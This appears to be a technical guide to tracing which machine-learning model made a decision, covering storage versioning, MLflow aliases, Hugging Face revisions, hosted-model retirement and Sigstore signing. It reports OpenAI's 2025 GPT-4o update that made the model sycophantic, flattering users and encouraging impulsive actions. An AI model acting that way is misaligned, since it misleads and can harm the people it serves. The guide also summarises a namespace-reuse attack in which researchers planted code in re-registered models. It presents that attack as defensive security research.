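Azure's defaults depend on how someone creates the storage account. Microsoft's *Choosing between blob soft delete and blob versioning* lists both features as off by default, but according to its setup guide, soft delete is on for accounts created in the Azure web portal. An engineer who creates accounts with a script, as larger companies often do, could therefore have less protection than a colleague who uses the portal. Soft delete can keep deleted files for up to 365 days, enough to cover the six months between the refusal and the complaint.

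Some Azure accounts use a hierarchical namespace, which arranges files in real folders. These accounts don't support versioning, and soft delete can restore deleted files but not overwritten ones. Soft delete alone would therefore not have saved the February weights, which the retraining job overwrote.

### Lifecycle rules that delete old copies

A team that keeps every copy can later limit its storage bill with lifecycle rules, which automatically delete files after a set time. In S3, a rule can apply to current files, noncurrent ones or both.

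Suppose the lender has versioning on and a rule that deletes noncurrent copies after 30 days. The count starts when a copy becomes noncurrent, so the February weights would become eligible for deletion on 9 April, 30 days after the overwrite. According to AWS's *Expiring objects*, nobody can recover a noncurrent copy once such a rule deletes it. By September, the weights would be gone, just as they would be without versioning.

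A rule can also keep the 1 to 100 most recent old copies, regardless of their age. If the lender's rule kept ten and the job retrained the model monthly, the February weights would survive until the following January. If the job retrained the model daily, ten newer copies would accumulate in less than two weeks, so the February weights would disappear at the 30-day limit.

Lifecycle rules are easy to overlook for three reasons. A new rule applies to files already in the bucket, so a rule added in June can delete copies from March. A bucket policy, which controls access to the files, doesn't stop a lifecycle rule even if it denies every action to everyone. And MLflow's version record doesn't change when S3 deletes the file. S3 can send a notification when a file expires, but someone has to set that up and read the messages.

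With versioning off, a rule that deletes current files removes them permanently. If the lender's bucket has a rule that deletes everything under "credit-risk/" after 180 days, version 7's weights will disappear in August. Anyone who then tries to load version 7 will get an error, which is easier to notice than the plausible score produced by the lender's overwritten file.

### Retention locks

A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting a stored copy until a set date. S3 provides this through Object Lock, which works only in buckets with versioning on. Lifecycle rules do not delete locked noncurrent copies, so a lock would protect the February weights from the 30-day rule.

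AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locking a stored copy. In compliance mode, no user can delete the copy or shorten its retention period, not even the root user. The only way to delete it early is to close the AWS account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. The S3 web console requests the override by default, so a user with that permission can delete a locked copy there without any extra step.

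Compliance mode is clearly better for evidence that a court or regulator might want, because the people who can override a governance lock may work for the team whose model is in dispute. But nobody can remove a compliance lock early, so if the lender accidentally locks 100 useless checkpoints for seven years, it will have to pay to store them for that long.

Choosing the lock's end date when saving the file is also hard. With a one-year lock from 20 February, the lender could delete version 7's weights the following February, even if it was still using them to score applicants. In September 2026, AWS announced a lock whose period starts when a later event occurs (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). The lender could put a two-year event hold on the weights when it registers version 7 and release the hold when it retires the model. S3 would then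 keep the weights for two more years. How long the law requires a lender to keep such files varies by country and type of decision.

Staff can also put a legal hold on a copy once a complaint arrives. The hold has no end date, but anyone with the relevant permission can remove it, which ends the protection immediately unless a retention period also applies.

None of these locks prevents a new write to the same key. If the February weights had been under a compliance lock on 10 March, the retraining job's write would still have succeeded. S3 would have kept the locked copy and made the new weights the current version, which the scoring service would have loaded the next day. The lender therefore needs a lock to preserve the weights and a separate key for each version so that its staff and software load the right ones. If it keeps a fixed key, it can save the S3 version ID with version 7 and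 use that ID to load the model.

### Deleting files through MLflow

MLflow's own clean-up command, "mlflow gc" (short for garbage collection), can remove a registered model's files. Deleted runs can be recovered until someone uses this command, which permanently removes them and their settings, metrics and files. The same applies to deleted logged models.

The command doesn't check whether a run's files belong to a registered model. Suppose the data scientist deletes 200 old runs from the list in April, including the February run behind version 7. If the lender's administrators run the command every night for runs that have been in the deleted state for more than 30 days, in May it will delete the files in the February run's folder. The documentation doesn't list registry entries among the things the command removes, so version 7 would still appear in the registry, with the ID of a run that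 no longer exists and the address of files that are gone.

The 30-day delay in this example is optional. Without it or any other filter, the command removes every run in the deleted state, including one that somebody deleted by mistake a minute earlier. Deleting an experiment, MLflow's name for a group of runs, also marks all its runs for deletion. As a safeguard, administrators can compare the IDs of the deleted runs with those in the registry before running the command.

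The opposite mismatch can also happen. If the address of a run's files is invalid, the command skips the files and carries on. The bucket may then contain weights whose training settings and test results are gone, with no record of what the weights are.

If the bucket has versioning on and the command's delete requests contain only the keys, S3 adds delete markers, and staff can recover the weights. They can recover the run's metadata only from a database backup.

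### Takeover of a bucket name and recent security flaws

So far, only the lender's own staff have damaged the files, and always by accident. An outsider may also be able to damage them, sometimes without breaking into the lender's systems. S3 bucket names are unique across all AWS accounts, but if the lender deletes an old bucket, a stranger can create a new one with the same name. MLflow would then send new models to the stranger's bucket, and an old registry entry could lead to whatever file the stranger put at its address.

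MLflow can check for this, but only if an administrator sets the variable MLFLOW_S3_EXPECTED_BUCKET_OWNER to the lender's AWS account number. MLflow then includes the number in every request to S3, and S3 rejects the request if another account owns the bucket. The check covers only requests that MLflow makes, so a scoring script that reads the bucket directly needs its own check. It also can't detect that the lender's own staff have deleted and recreated a bucket, because the account number stays the same.

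Flaws in the MLflow server have also exposed model files:

- In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) reported that attackers could overwrite other users' files on servers that handle uploads for their users. Someone who later loaded such a file could end up running the attacker's code. The advisory lists MLflow 3.10.0 as the release that fixes the flaw.
- In April 2026, the vulnerability database OSV published OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), which describes a flaw that let users download models from experiments they had no permission to see. It affects releases up to 3.10.1.
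- SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148*, from a security company's database, describes a flaw in releases before 3.15.0 that let logged-in users reach the file directories of other users.

None of the three flaws affects release 3.15.0 or later. But even if the lender updated its server in June, the files may have been unsafe in March. When the applicant complains, the investigator should find out which release the lender was running when it saved and loaded version 7. The overwriting flaw matters most for provenance because an attacker could have used it to do deliberately what the retraining job did on 10 March, leaving just as little trace in the registry.

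### Hugging Face Storage Buckets

MLflow can now also store model files in Hugging Face Storage Buckets. The buckets have an S3-compatible interface, so a team can switch to them by changing an address and a few credentials. The new buckets may not behave like the old ones, which matters to a lender that relies on old copies of its files.

Hugging Face's storage buckets keep no file history, according to *Storage Buckets*. A new file overwrites the old one, and a deleted file is gone immediately and can't be recovered. Teams can't change this with a setting. Hugging Face's *S3 Compatibility* lists object versioning, lifecycle rules and bucket policies as unsupported by the S3 interface.

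The interface also accepts request headers and parameters for those features but ignores them. If the lender moves its files from S3 and an old script requests the February weights by version ID, the script will presumably get whatever file is now at the key, without an error. An investigator could easily mistake it for the February file.

Hugging Face (2026) introduced these buckets in March 2026 as storage for checkpoints, logs and other files that change often. It recommended its Git-based repositories, which keep a full history, for anything stable, such as finished models. MLflow saves finished models and working files in the same artefact store, and the S3-like interface gives no access to the repositories. The team would therefore have to publish each approved model to a repository separately. For now, that means uploading it again, because Hugging Face hasn't built a direct transfer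 from buckets.

MLflow's separate folders still help, as they do on S3. A team with its own upload scripts can add the If-None-Match condition, which can make a write fail if the key already has a file. That would have stopped the job on 10 March. But the team can't force everyone to use the condition, because there are no bucket policies.

Synchronising folders can also delete files. Hugging Face's sync command has an option that removes files from the bucket if they no longer exist on the user's computer. A data scientist who clears old checkpoints from her disk and then runs the command with this option will also delete them from the bucket. The command can preview the changes first, which is worth doing.

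Hugging Face buckets are safer in two ways. They have no lifecycle rules, so a forgotten rule can't delete a file. Each bucket also belongs to a named user or organisation, so a stranger can't take over a deleted bucket's name without controlling the owner's name on Hugging Face.

### What it costs to keep every version

People usually object to keeping every version because of the price. S3 charges for each version as a complete file, even if it differs from the previous one by a single byte.

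The table covers two cases. A lender retrains a 2 GB model every day for a year and keeps all 365 copies. A developer of language models keeps 100 checkpoints of 140 GB each, about the size of a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. Prices vary by region and contract, so the table assumes 2.3 US cents per gigabyte per month, a long-standing list price for S3's standard storage in the United States. The last row applies the discount of up to 40% for storing rarely used files, from AWS's *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA* (2026).

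| | 2 GB model, daily for a year | 100 checkpoints of 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 730 GB | 14,000 GB |
| Cost per month, standard storage | $16.79 | $322 |
| Cost per month, 40% cheaper | $10.07 | $193.20 |

The lender's monthly bill would reach $16.79 only at the end of the year, when all the copies were stored, and the first year would cost about $101 in total. A single disputed loan would probably cost more than that in staff time, so a lender with a model of this size has no good financial reason to overwrite its weights. Since July 2026, a lender has been able to move each copy to the cheaper storage on the day the copy is created, rather than after 30 days, and still open the file within milliseconds.

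The developer's $322 a month comes to $3,864 a year for one training run, and a company with dozens of runs may well object to that. But it doesn't need to keep every checkpoint to trace decisions, only the ones it released. If it released four of the 100, they take up 560 GB and cost $12.88 a month to store, less than the lender's daily models. It can lock those four, tag the rest, and set a lifecycle rule that deletes only files with that tag.

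Some storage services also charge less for similar files. Hugging Face splits files into chunks and stores identical chunks once, and its Enterprise customers pay only for the unique chunks. This saves them a lot when large parts of a model stay frozen between checkpoints. The lender would save much less on a credit model it retrains from scratch, since nearly all of the weights change each time. Deduplication doesn't recover overwritten files, so the team still has to save each checkpoint under its own key.

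## Names that can point to different models over time

A lender can lose track of which model it used to refuse an applicant, even if nobody overwrites a model file. Its scoring service may request the model by a name such as "champion", which staff can reassign from one version to another. The same request could then load one model in March and a different one in September.

### Fixed and movable references

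A fixed reference always denotes the same model. A movable reference denotes whichever model someone last attached to it. Some fixed references are more dependable than others:

| Reference | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | the SHA-256 value of the weights | nothing, because different bytes have a different digest |
| Commit hash | a commit in a model's Git repository | the files can't change, but the owner can delete the repository |
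| Version number | credit-risk, version 7 | the files, if the registry only points to them |
| Alias | credit-risk, "champion" | staff can move it to any version |
| "Latest" | credit-risk, "latest" | moves whenever someone registers a new version |
| Branch | "main" in a Git repository | moves with every new commit |
| Product name | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | the provider can replace the model |

Git computes a commit's hash from the project's files and history, so nobody can change the files without changing the hash. The reliability of a version number depends on the registry's rules and, as the overwritten weights showed, on the storage behind it.

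"Latest" is the riskiest choice for a lender because it moves automatically when someone registers a new version. If a colleague registers an experimental model as version 9, every program set to load the latest version will load it the next time the program starts. In MLflow, Jasapara reserved "latest" and labels such as "v7" so that users can't use them as aliases. Otherwise, someone could give version 8 the alias "v7".

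A command that omits the version can also use different models over time. On Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, one version of each model must always have the alias "default", according to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*. A command that names no version uses the default version, and staff can move the alias to another one.

### How "champion" moves from version 7 to version 8

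MLflow introduced aliases in March 2023 with MLflow's *Add Registered Model Alias Endpoints and Update RegisteredModel/ModelVersion Payloads* (2023). Each registered model has a map from aliases to version numbers, so "champion" can point to only one version at a time. MLflow suggests using this alias for the version that handles live requests and moving it to change the live model. The change may not take effect everywhere at once:

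1. 24 February: The lender starts its scoring service on two servers, A and B. Both request "champion", which points to version 7, and load that version into memory.
2. 2 March, 16:00: The data scientist moves "champion" to version 8. MLflow changes one entry in its map. Neither server looks at the map again, so both keep using version 7.
3. 3 March, 02:00: Server B restarts after a security update. It requests "champion" and loads version 8.
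4. 3 March, 10:12: The applicant's request goes to server A. Version 7 gives her a score of 612, and the lender refuses her because the cut-off is 620.
5. 3 March, 10:13: Another applicant with identical details reaches server B. Version 8 gives him 625, and he gets his loan.
6. 5 March: Server A restarts and loads version 8.

According to *Deploy MLflow models as REST APIs*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, MLflow's server command loads the version an alias points to and then starts the server. A team can write a service that checks the alias every minute, which shortens the time the old version stays in use after the alias moves but doesn't eliminate it.

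In September, the map shows only where "champion" points now. If the data scientist had kept a note of when she moved it, staff would see that "champion" already pointed to version 8 on the morning of 3 March and wrongly conclude that version 8 refused the applicant. To work out from the alias which version did, they would also need to know when each server restarted and which one handled the applicant's request.

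It may also be unclear who chose the new champion. Arm's tutorial uses a script that compares the accuracy of all registered versions and gives the alias "production" to the best one. That is fine for a tutorial about iris flowers, but at the lender, the same script could put a model into service that the credit officer had never seen. The model might have scored best because someone had tested it on easier data.

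### Logging the resolved version

The lender can avoid this problem by logging the resolved version, which is the exact version or digest that the name pointed to when the service loaded the model. The service should look up the version before it loads anything:

1. It asks MLflow which version "champion" points to and gets the answer 7.
2. It loads version 7 by number.
3. It computes a digest that covers all the files it loaded.
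4. It adds the version and the digest to the record of every prediction until it next loads a model.

If the service instead loads "champion" and then looks up its version number, someone may move the alias between the two steps, which would put the wrong number in the log.

A minimal record for the applicant might look like this, with the digest shortened:

```json
{
  "prediction_id": "p-90417",
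  "time": "2026-03-03T10:12:44Z",
  "requested_model": "models:/credit-risk@champion",
  "resolved_version": 7,
  "model_sha256": "9f2b61...c04e",
  "input_id": "application-58213-copy-1",
  "score": 612,
  "cutoff": 620
}
```

The input ID refers to a saved copy of her application because she may later correct the original. The log includes the cut-off because the model artefact may not contain it. A log that identifies the model only as "champion" is of little use to a lender that is legally required to keep logs.

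Adding a full digest to a million prediction records takes only about 64 MB. A team could instead log the version once, when the server starts, and put only a server ID in each record, but an investigator would then have to match the two logs. If one start-up entry is missing, every later prediction from that server has no recorded version.

### Why teams use movable names

An alias lets the lender move every program that uses the model to a new version with a single change. If the lender instead wrote "version 7" into each program, every new version would require changes to the website, the branch software and the nightly batch job, and one team might forget. An alias also makes mistakes easy to undo. If version 8 starts refusing nearly everyone, the data scientist can move "champion" back to version 7 and restart the servers.

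*Model Gateway* (Wu and Morin, 2025) describes a platform that the drug company Eli Lilly built around this idea. The company's scientists use many models to predict the properties of molecules, and they previously had to keep updating version numbers in their code. Differences between versions also made results hard to reproduce. On the platform, each model's owner chooses a default version, so the scientists no longer have to edit their code when a new one comes out.

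This saves the scientists work, but it could bring back the reproducibility problem. The platform's audit log includes a request ID, the model ID, the input and the job status, but Wu and Morin don't mention a version. Unless the model ID identifies a version, a chemist who gets a different result six months later can't tell from the log whether the model has changed.

The platform also supports consensus models, which combine the predictions of several other models. In one example, the platform adds two predictions if the first is zero or less, and otherwise multiplies them:

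result = *a* + *b* if *a* ≤ 0, and *a* × *b* otherwise

The definition identifies both models by name but not by version. Suppose *b* is 5, and a new default version of the first model changes *a* from −0.1 to 0.1. The result falls from 4.9 to 0.5, although the chemist has used the same formula, names and molecule. The log for a consensus model therefore needs to include the resolved version of every component model.

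Movable names are still useful despite these problems. A service can request a model by alias and log the version it receives, which keeps the convenience and adds a few fields to the log.

### Revisions on Hugging Face

On a public model hub, people outside the lender can also change which model a name refers to. Suppose the lender uses a language model from Hugging Face to read payslips and passes the applicant's income to credit-risk. If the publisher uploads new weights that count a bonus as regular income, version 7 of credit-risk will give some applicants different scores, even though nobody at the lender has changed anything.

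Each model on Hugging Face has its own Git repository. Developers usually load a model by passing the publisher's name and the model's name to a function called from_pretrained. By default, they get the newest files on the main branch. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can choose a particular version with the "revision" parameter.

Pinning ties a program to one fixed version of a model. The revision it specifies should be a commit hash, because a branch moves and a repository's owner can move a tag, Git's label for a particular commit. Many programs load the tokenizer and the weights with separate calls, and both calls need the same hash. Otherwise, the program could combine the old weights with a new tokenizer that doesn't suit them.

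Pinning doesn't stop a publisher from deleting a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that open weights make stable versions possible but do not guarantee them, since a model can become inaccessible. The lender should therefore keep its own copy of the payslip model.

Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 open-source projects that used models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. Only 47 of them (12%) pinned a model to a specific version, always in the code and never in the configuration files or documentation.

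Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, searched 200 open-source systems that use language models, including hosted ones. Their tool found unpinned models in 72 systems (36%) and raised 2,472 alerts, or about 34 per affected system. The researchers suggest that once a team adopts a movable name, it repeats the name throughout its code. They checked 23 of the alerts by hand and found 22 correct, but they didn't measure how many cases the tool missed. Missed cases may be one reason why their figure is so much lower than the 88% of projects without a version in the other study. The two samples also differ, and neither percentage necessarily applies to all software.

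Projects rarely switch models on purpose. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,988 releases of 323 projects. Developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (14%), about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They documented model changes less routinely than library changes, but were more likely to give a reason when they did. The study compared successive releases of each project, so it would not count new weights that a publisher uploaded under the same name. A project that doesn't pin its model versions can therefore have changed models several times without its releases showing it.

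### How publishers name and change versions

Users can rarely tell a language model's version from its name on Hugging Face. In 2024, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* reported that only 3,471 of 52,227 language models (6.64%) had a version in their names. A sample of 384 names contained 148 different naming conventions. About two thirds of the names with versions used whole numbers such as "v2". Users also couldn't infer much from a change in version number, because major and minor releases showed no significant difference in the kinds of changes they contained.

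The same study's abstract says that names and documentation fail to reflect 40.87% of changes to weight files, but its results section gives 40.87% as the share of all file changes that affected weight files. The researchers also estimate that version names reflect 0.66% of weight-file changes. That percentage matches 3,471 divided by about 524,000, but the first number counts models and the second counts weight-file changes. The simpler finding that about 93% of the names had no version is safer to rely on.

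A model's training code and weights often have separate histories. Many publishers develop the code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared the two sites for 904 variants from 325 model families. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to reach Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of the families, activity on the two sites hardly overlapped. The study compared the timing of changes but did not trace each one between the sites, so it can't show exactly how many never reached Hugging Face.

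One example is an Indonesian version of the language model BERT. Its Hugging Face repository had no activity from 23 June to 22 September 2020. Meanwhile, contributors on GitHub changed the base model in the code, corrected model names and added a training script. Anyone who downloaded the weights in August and read the latest code on GitHub could easily have assumed that the code matched the weights.

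In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them. The publishers most often favoured standard names, compulsory semantic versioning and a diagram of each model's ancestors. One publisher hoped that clear names would end the need to ask colleagues "where they stored the latest model weights". The users prioritised a compulsory documentation template and disclosure of parent models.

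Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users who responded had managed to trace a model's lineage. About 7% of invited publishers and 5% of users responded, and they probably cared more about the subject than most. Compulsory version numbers would help, but a hub can't easily tell whether a publisher has chosen the right number. A commit hash is less readable, but it doesn't depend on the publisher's judgement.

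### Re-registering abandoned names

A name can also point to a different model after the original owner deletes their account. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old name. Programs that requested the model by name would then download the new one.

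The danger is easier to miss if the publisher transfers the model to another account before deleting the original account. Suppose a company called PaySoft publishes the lender's payslip model. A larger company buys PaySoft, moves the model to its own account and deletes PaySoft's. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the lender's program keeps working and nobody updates it. If an attacker then registers "PaySoft" and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect stops, and the program loads the attacker's files. Without the transfer, the program would fail once PaySoft's account was gone, which would give the lender a chance to notice the problem.

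Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offered models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues included models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to names an attacker could claim.

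The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks models whose publishers have disappeared. But when they published their findings, the researchers warned that anyone who loads models by name alone was still at risk. They recommend pinning models to a specific commit, copying important models to trusted storage and searching code for model names that strangers could claim.

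A commit hash works well here because the attacker's new files would have a different one. The lender's program would request a commit that didn't exist in the new repository and fail instead of loading the wrong model. A branch name would give no protection, since the attacker's repository would have a "main" branch too.

### Hosted models and their retirement dates

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Customers can't download its weights or compute a digest, so they depend on the provider's names to identify it. Some names include a date and refer to one snapshot of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The shorter name gpt-4o can later refer to a different snapshot. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* lists three dated versions of GPT-4o and warns that the default may change when a new one comes out. According to Mahmoudi and colleagues,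 the weights, prompts or safety filters behind such a name can change without notice.

A name may refer to one fixed model even if it doesn't include a date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists claude-opus-4-5-20251101 alongside newer models with undated names, such as claude-opus-5-5 and claude-fable-5-2. Customers have to check the provider's documentation to find out whether the newer names always point to the same model.

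Even a fixed name eventually stops working. These were some of the retirement dates in early December 2026:

| Model | Provider's notice | Retirement | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

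Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. GPT-4o received only three months' notice. Amazon sets its own dates for Claude models on its cloud service, Amazon Bedrock, and these may differ from Anthropic's, so a log should also identify the platform.

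These periods are short compared with the time a complaint takes to arrive. Suppose the lender's payslip reader was a hosted model, claude-sonnet-4-20250514, and the lender logged that exact name on 3 March. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 14 April and shut it down on 15 June. When the applicant complains in September, staff know exactly which model read her payslip, but a request to it returns an error, so they can't test whether it misread her income. The lender should therefore have saved the payslip and the model's income figure so that somebody could compare them.

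*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. This is better than deletion, but for now customers can't use most retired models. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which a lender could ask about before the shutdown date.

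Retiring a model can also cause confusion about its undated name. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would survive the shutdown of its only listed snapshot, and which model it would then point to. According to OpenAI's current list, both names stop working on 11 December. Anthropic likewise retires the undated names of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together with the dated ones. This is better for traceability than redirecting the names to newer models, because a redirect may go unnoticed for months, while a program that fails needs attention.

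Providers also revise their notices. Anthropic's entry for January 2025 now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement for Claude 2, although Opus 4.8 did not exist at the time. To find out what the provider advised when the lender chose a replacement, an investigator will need a saved copy of the page or the original email.

Request settings can become obsolete too. Mahmoudi and colleagues advise developers to specify the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, so that a change in the default doesn't alter the results. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests to that version now return an error if they include it. To repeat an old request, the lender may need the old version of the interface as well as the old model.

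### GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Llama 4 Maverick

Product names are the hardest to trace because they are often all that users see. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said on 2 May that its pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on releases had measured sycophancy.

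OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, late on 27 April. The next day OpenAI began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, the name GPT-4o had covered the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different prompt. A digest of the weights would not distinguish the last two. If someone saved a troubling conversation on 28 April, the label "GPT-4o" would not show whether it came from the updated model or the restored one. Providers like movable names because they can withdraw an update, as OpenAI did here, without asking users to do anything.

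In the second case, two models had nearly the same name at the same time. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

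LMArena said a few days later that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on its site, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a customised version optimised for human preference. It then ranked the public version, which placed far lower. The full name identified the experimental version, but the shortened name "Maverick" could refer to either. A company that downloaded the public weights because of the original ranking would have received a different model from the one tested.

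## Digests, signatures and bills of materials for models

A digest can reveal that a registry entry points to the wrong files, but MLflow's version record has no field for one, and a digest stored in a tag is easy to replace. An organization can instead list the digests of all the model's files in a separate document, called a manifest, and sign it.

A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a document and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if the document has changed or if someone signed it with a different key.

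### Signing and checking a three-file model

Suppose version 7 of credit-risk has three files. On 20 February, the training job computes the SHA-256 digest of each one and writes this manifest, shown here with invented and shortened digests:

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| model.bin | 41d7...0a9e |
| config.json | c83b...77f2 |
| preprocess.py | 5e10...b6d4 |

The job signs the manifest and saves the signature beside the model. It also combines the three digests into a root hash, a single digest that represents the whole model. For version 7, the root hash is 9f2b61...c04e, the value in the applicant's prediction record.

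When the scoring service loads version 7, it should make two checks. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for an open-source signing library, gives them in this order:

1. The program checks the signature on the manifest, using the key or identity that the lender expects.
2. The program computes the digests of the files on disk again and compares them with the manifest. Every file must match.

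On 10 March, the retraining job overwrites model.bin, and the next day the scoring service restarts. The first check passes because the manifest hasn't changed, but the second fails because model.bin has a new digest, although the other two files still match. The service doesn't load version 7, so the lender learns about the overwrite in March instead of September. To restore the February weights, the lender still needs a copy of them, perhaps one under a retention lock, because nobody can recover a file from its digest.

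Other changes would give different results:

| What happens to version 7 | Signature check | File check |
|---|---|---|
| A job overwrites model.bin | passes | fails |
| An attacker replaces model.bin and edits the manifest to match | fails | would pass |
| An attacker replaces model.bin and signs a new manifest with another key | fails | would pass |
| Someone copies version 6 and its signature over version 7 | passes | passes |

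The last change gets through because the lender did sign those files, though not as version 7. To catch it, the lender can sign a second statement that binds the registry entry "credit-risk, version 7" to the exact bytes identified by root hash 9f2b61...c04e. The service would then reject version 6 because its root hash is different.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing the whole manifest once instead of signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine February's weights with April's preprocessing code, and every file would still pass verification.

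A manifest protects only the files it lists. The signing library lets users leave files out, which is reasonable for a README. But if the lender left out preprocess.py, someone could change it from monthly to yearly income and both checks would still pass. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. The lender should avoid that option if its service runs whatever code it finds in the folder.

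The coalition advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after creating it, and users to verify it just before loading. If the lender signs only when it publishes the model, an insider could change the weights beforehand and get a valid signature on the altered files.

A failed check must also stop the model from loading. Version 1.0.1 of the signing library fixed a bug that made its command-line tool report success when verification had failed. A deployment script that relied on the earlier tool could have loaded an altered model. The lender can test its service by changing one byte in a copy of version 7 and trying to load it.

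### How long it takes to hash 140 GB

Checking a large model takes somewhere between a few seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the computer. PyPI's *Model Signing*, the library's page on the main repository for Python packages, lists times for a 14 GB language model. Multiplying them by ten gives an estimate for 140 GB:

| Computer and method | 14 GB, measured | 140 GB, estimated |
|---|---|---|
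| 48 virtual processors, files split into 1 GB pieces | 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 48 virtual processors, files not split | 11.8 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors, either method | about 2 minutes | about 20 minutes |

The developers ran each test only once, with an early version of the library. The fastest estimate holds only if the computer can read almost 8 GB per second. If the model comes over a network at 1 GB per second, reading it takes 140 seconds regardless of processor speed.

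The lender's own model is much smaller. In the same tests, verifying a 2.8 GB model took at most 26 seconds, even on the small computer. The service needs to do this only when it loads the model, not for every applicant.

### Model signing with Sigstore

Other organisations can check the lender's signatures more easily if everyone uses the same format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published such a format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature file contains a list of the model's files with their digests and a signature that covers the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so it works with any model format.

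OMS accepts ordinary private keys, but a company has to keep such a key secret for years. Anyone who stole the lender's key could sign any model in the lender's name. The lender would then have to replace the key and work out which earlier signatures it could still trust.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, ties each signature to a login instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* outlines the process, which would work like this at the lender:

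1. The data scientist logs in with her Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated training job can use an identity from the platform that runs it.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. Her program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
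5. Her program saves the certificate and proof of the log entry with the signature, so anyone can verify the model after the certificate expires.

Whoever verifies the model has to specify the signer they expect, because anyone with a Google account can produce a valid signature.

The public log helps a company discover signatures that it did not authorise. Google (2025) notes that anyone can audit the log for signatures on malicious files. But the log does not prevent a thief from using the data scientist's account to sign a model, and the theft may go unnoticed unless the lender monitors the log for signatures made under its own identities.

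The log is also useful in a dispute, because the lender could alter its own records after the complaint but not Sigstore's public log. An entry from 20 February shows that the signed manifest existed two weeks before the refusal.

In return, the lender reveals who signed a model and when. The signing library also supports private Sigstore installations, which keep those details inside the company, but a log that the lender runs itself is much weaker evidence in the lender's favour.

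If an automated job signs the model, the signature identifies the job, so the lender still needs a separate record of who approved version 7.

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a publisher that signs its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including a 131.43 GB version of Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs with its own private key and publishes the matching certificate. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, it has since extended OMS signatures to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

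NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how to find the signature for a model that is already running. The start-up log contains a 64-character profile ID, and a file inside the software container links that ID to a version in the catalogue, where the user can download the version's files and signature. The example container has the tag "latest", which can be moved to a newer container, so anyone investigating a past decision would also need to know which container was running at the time.

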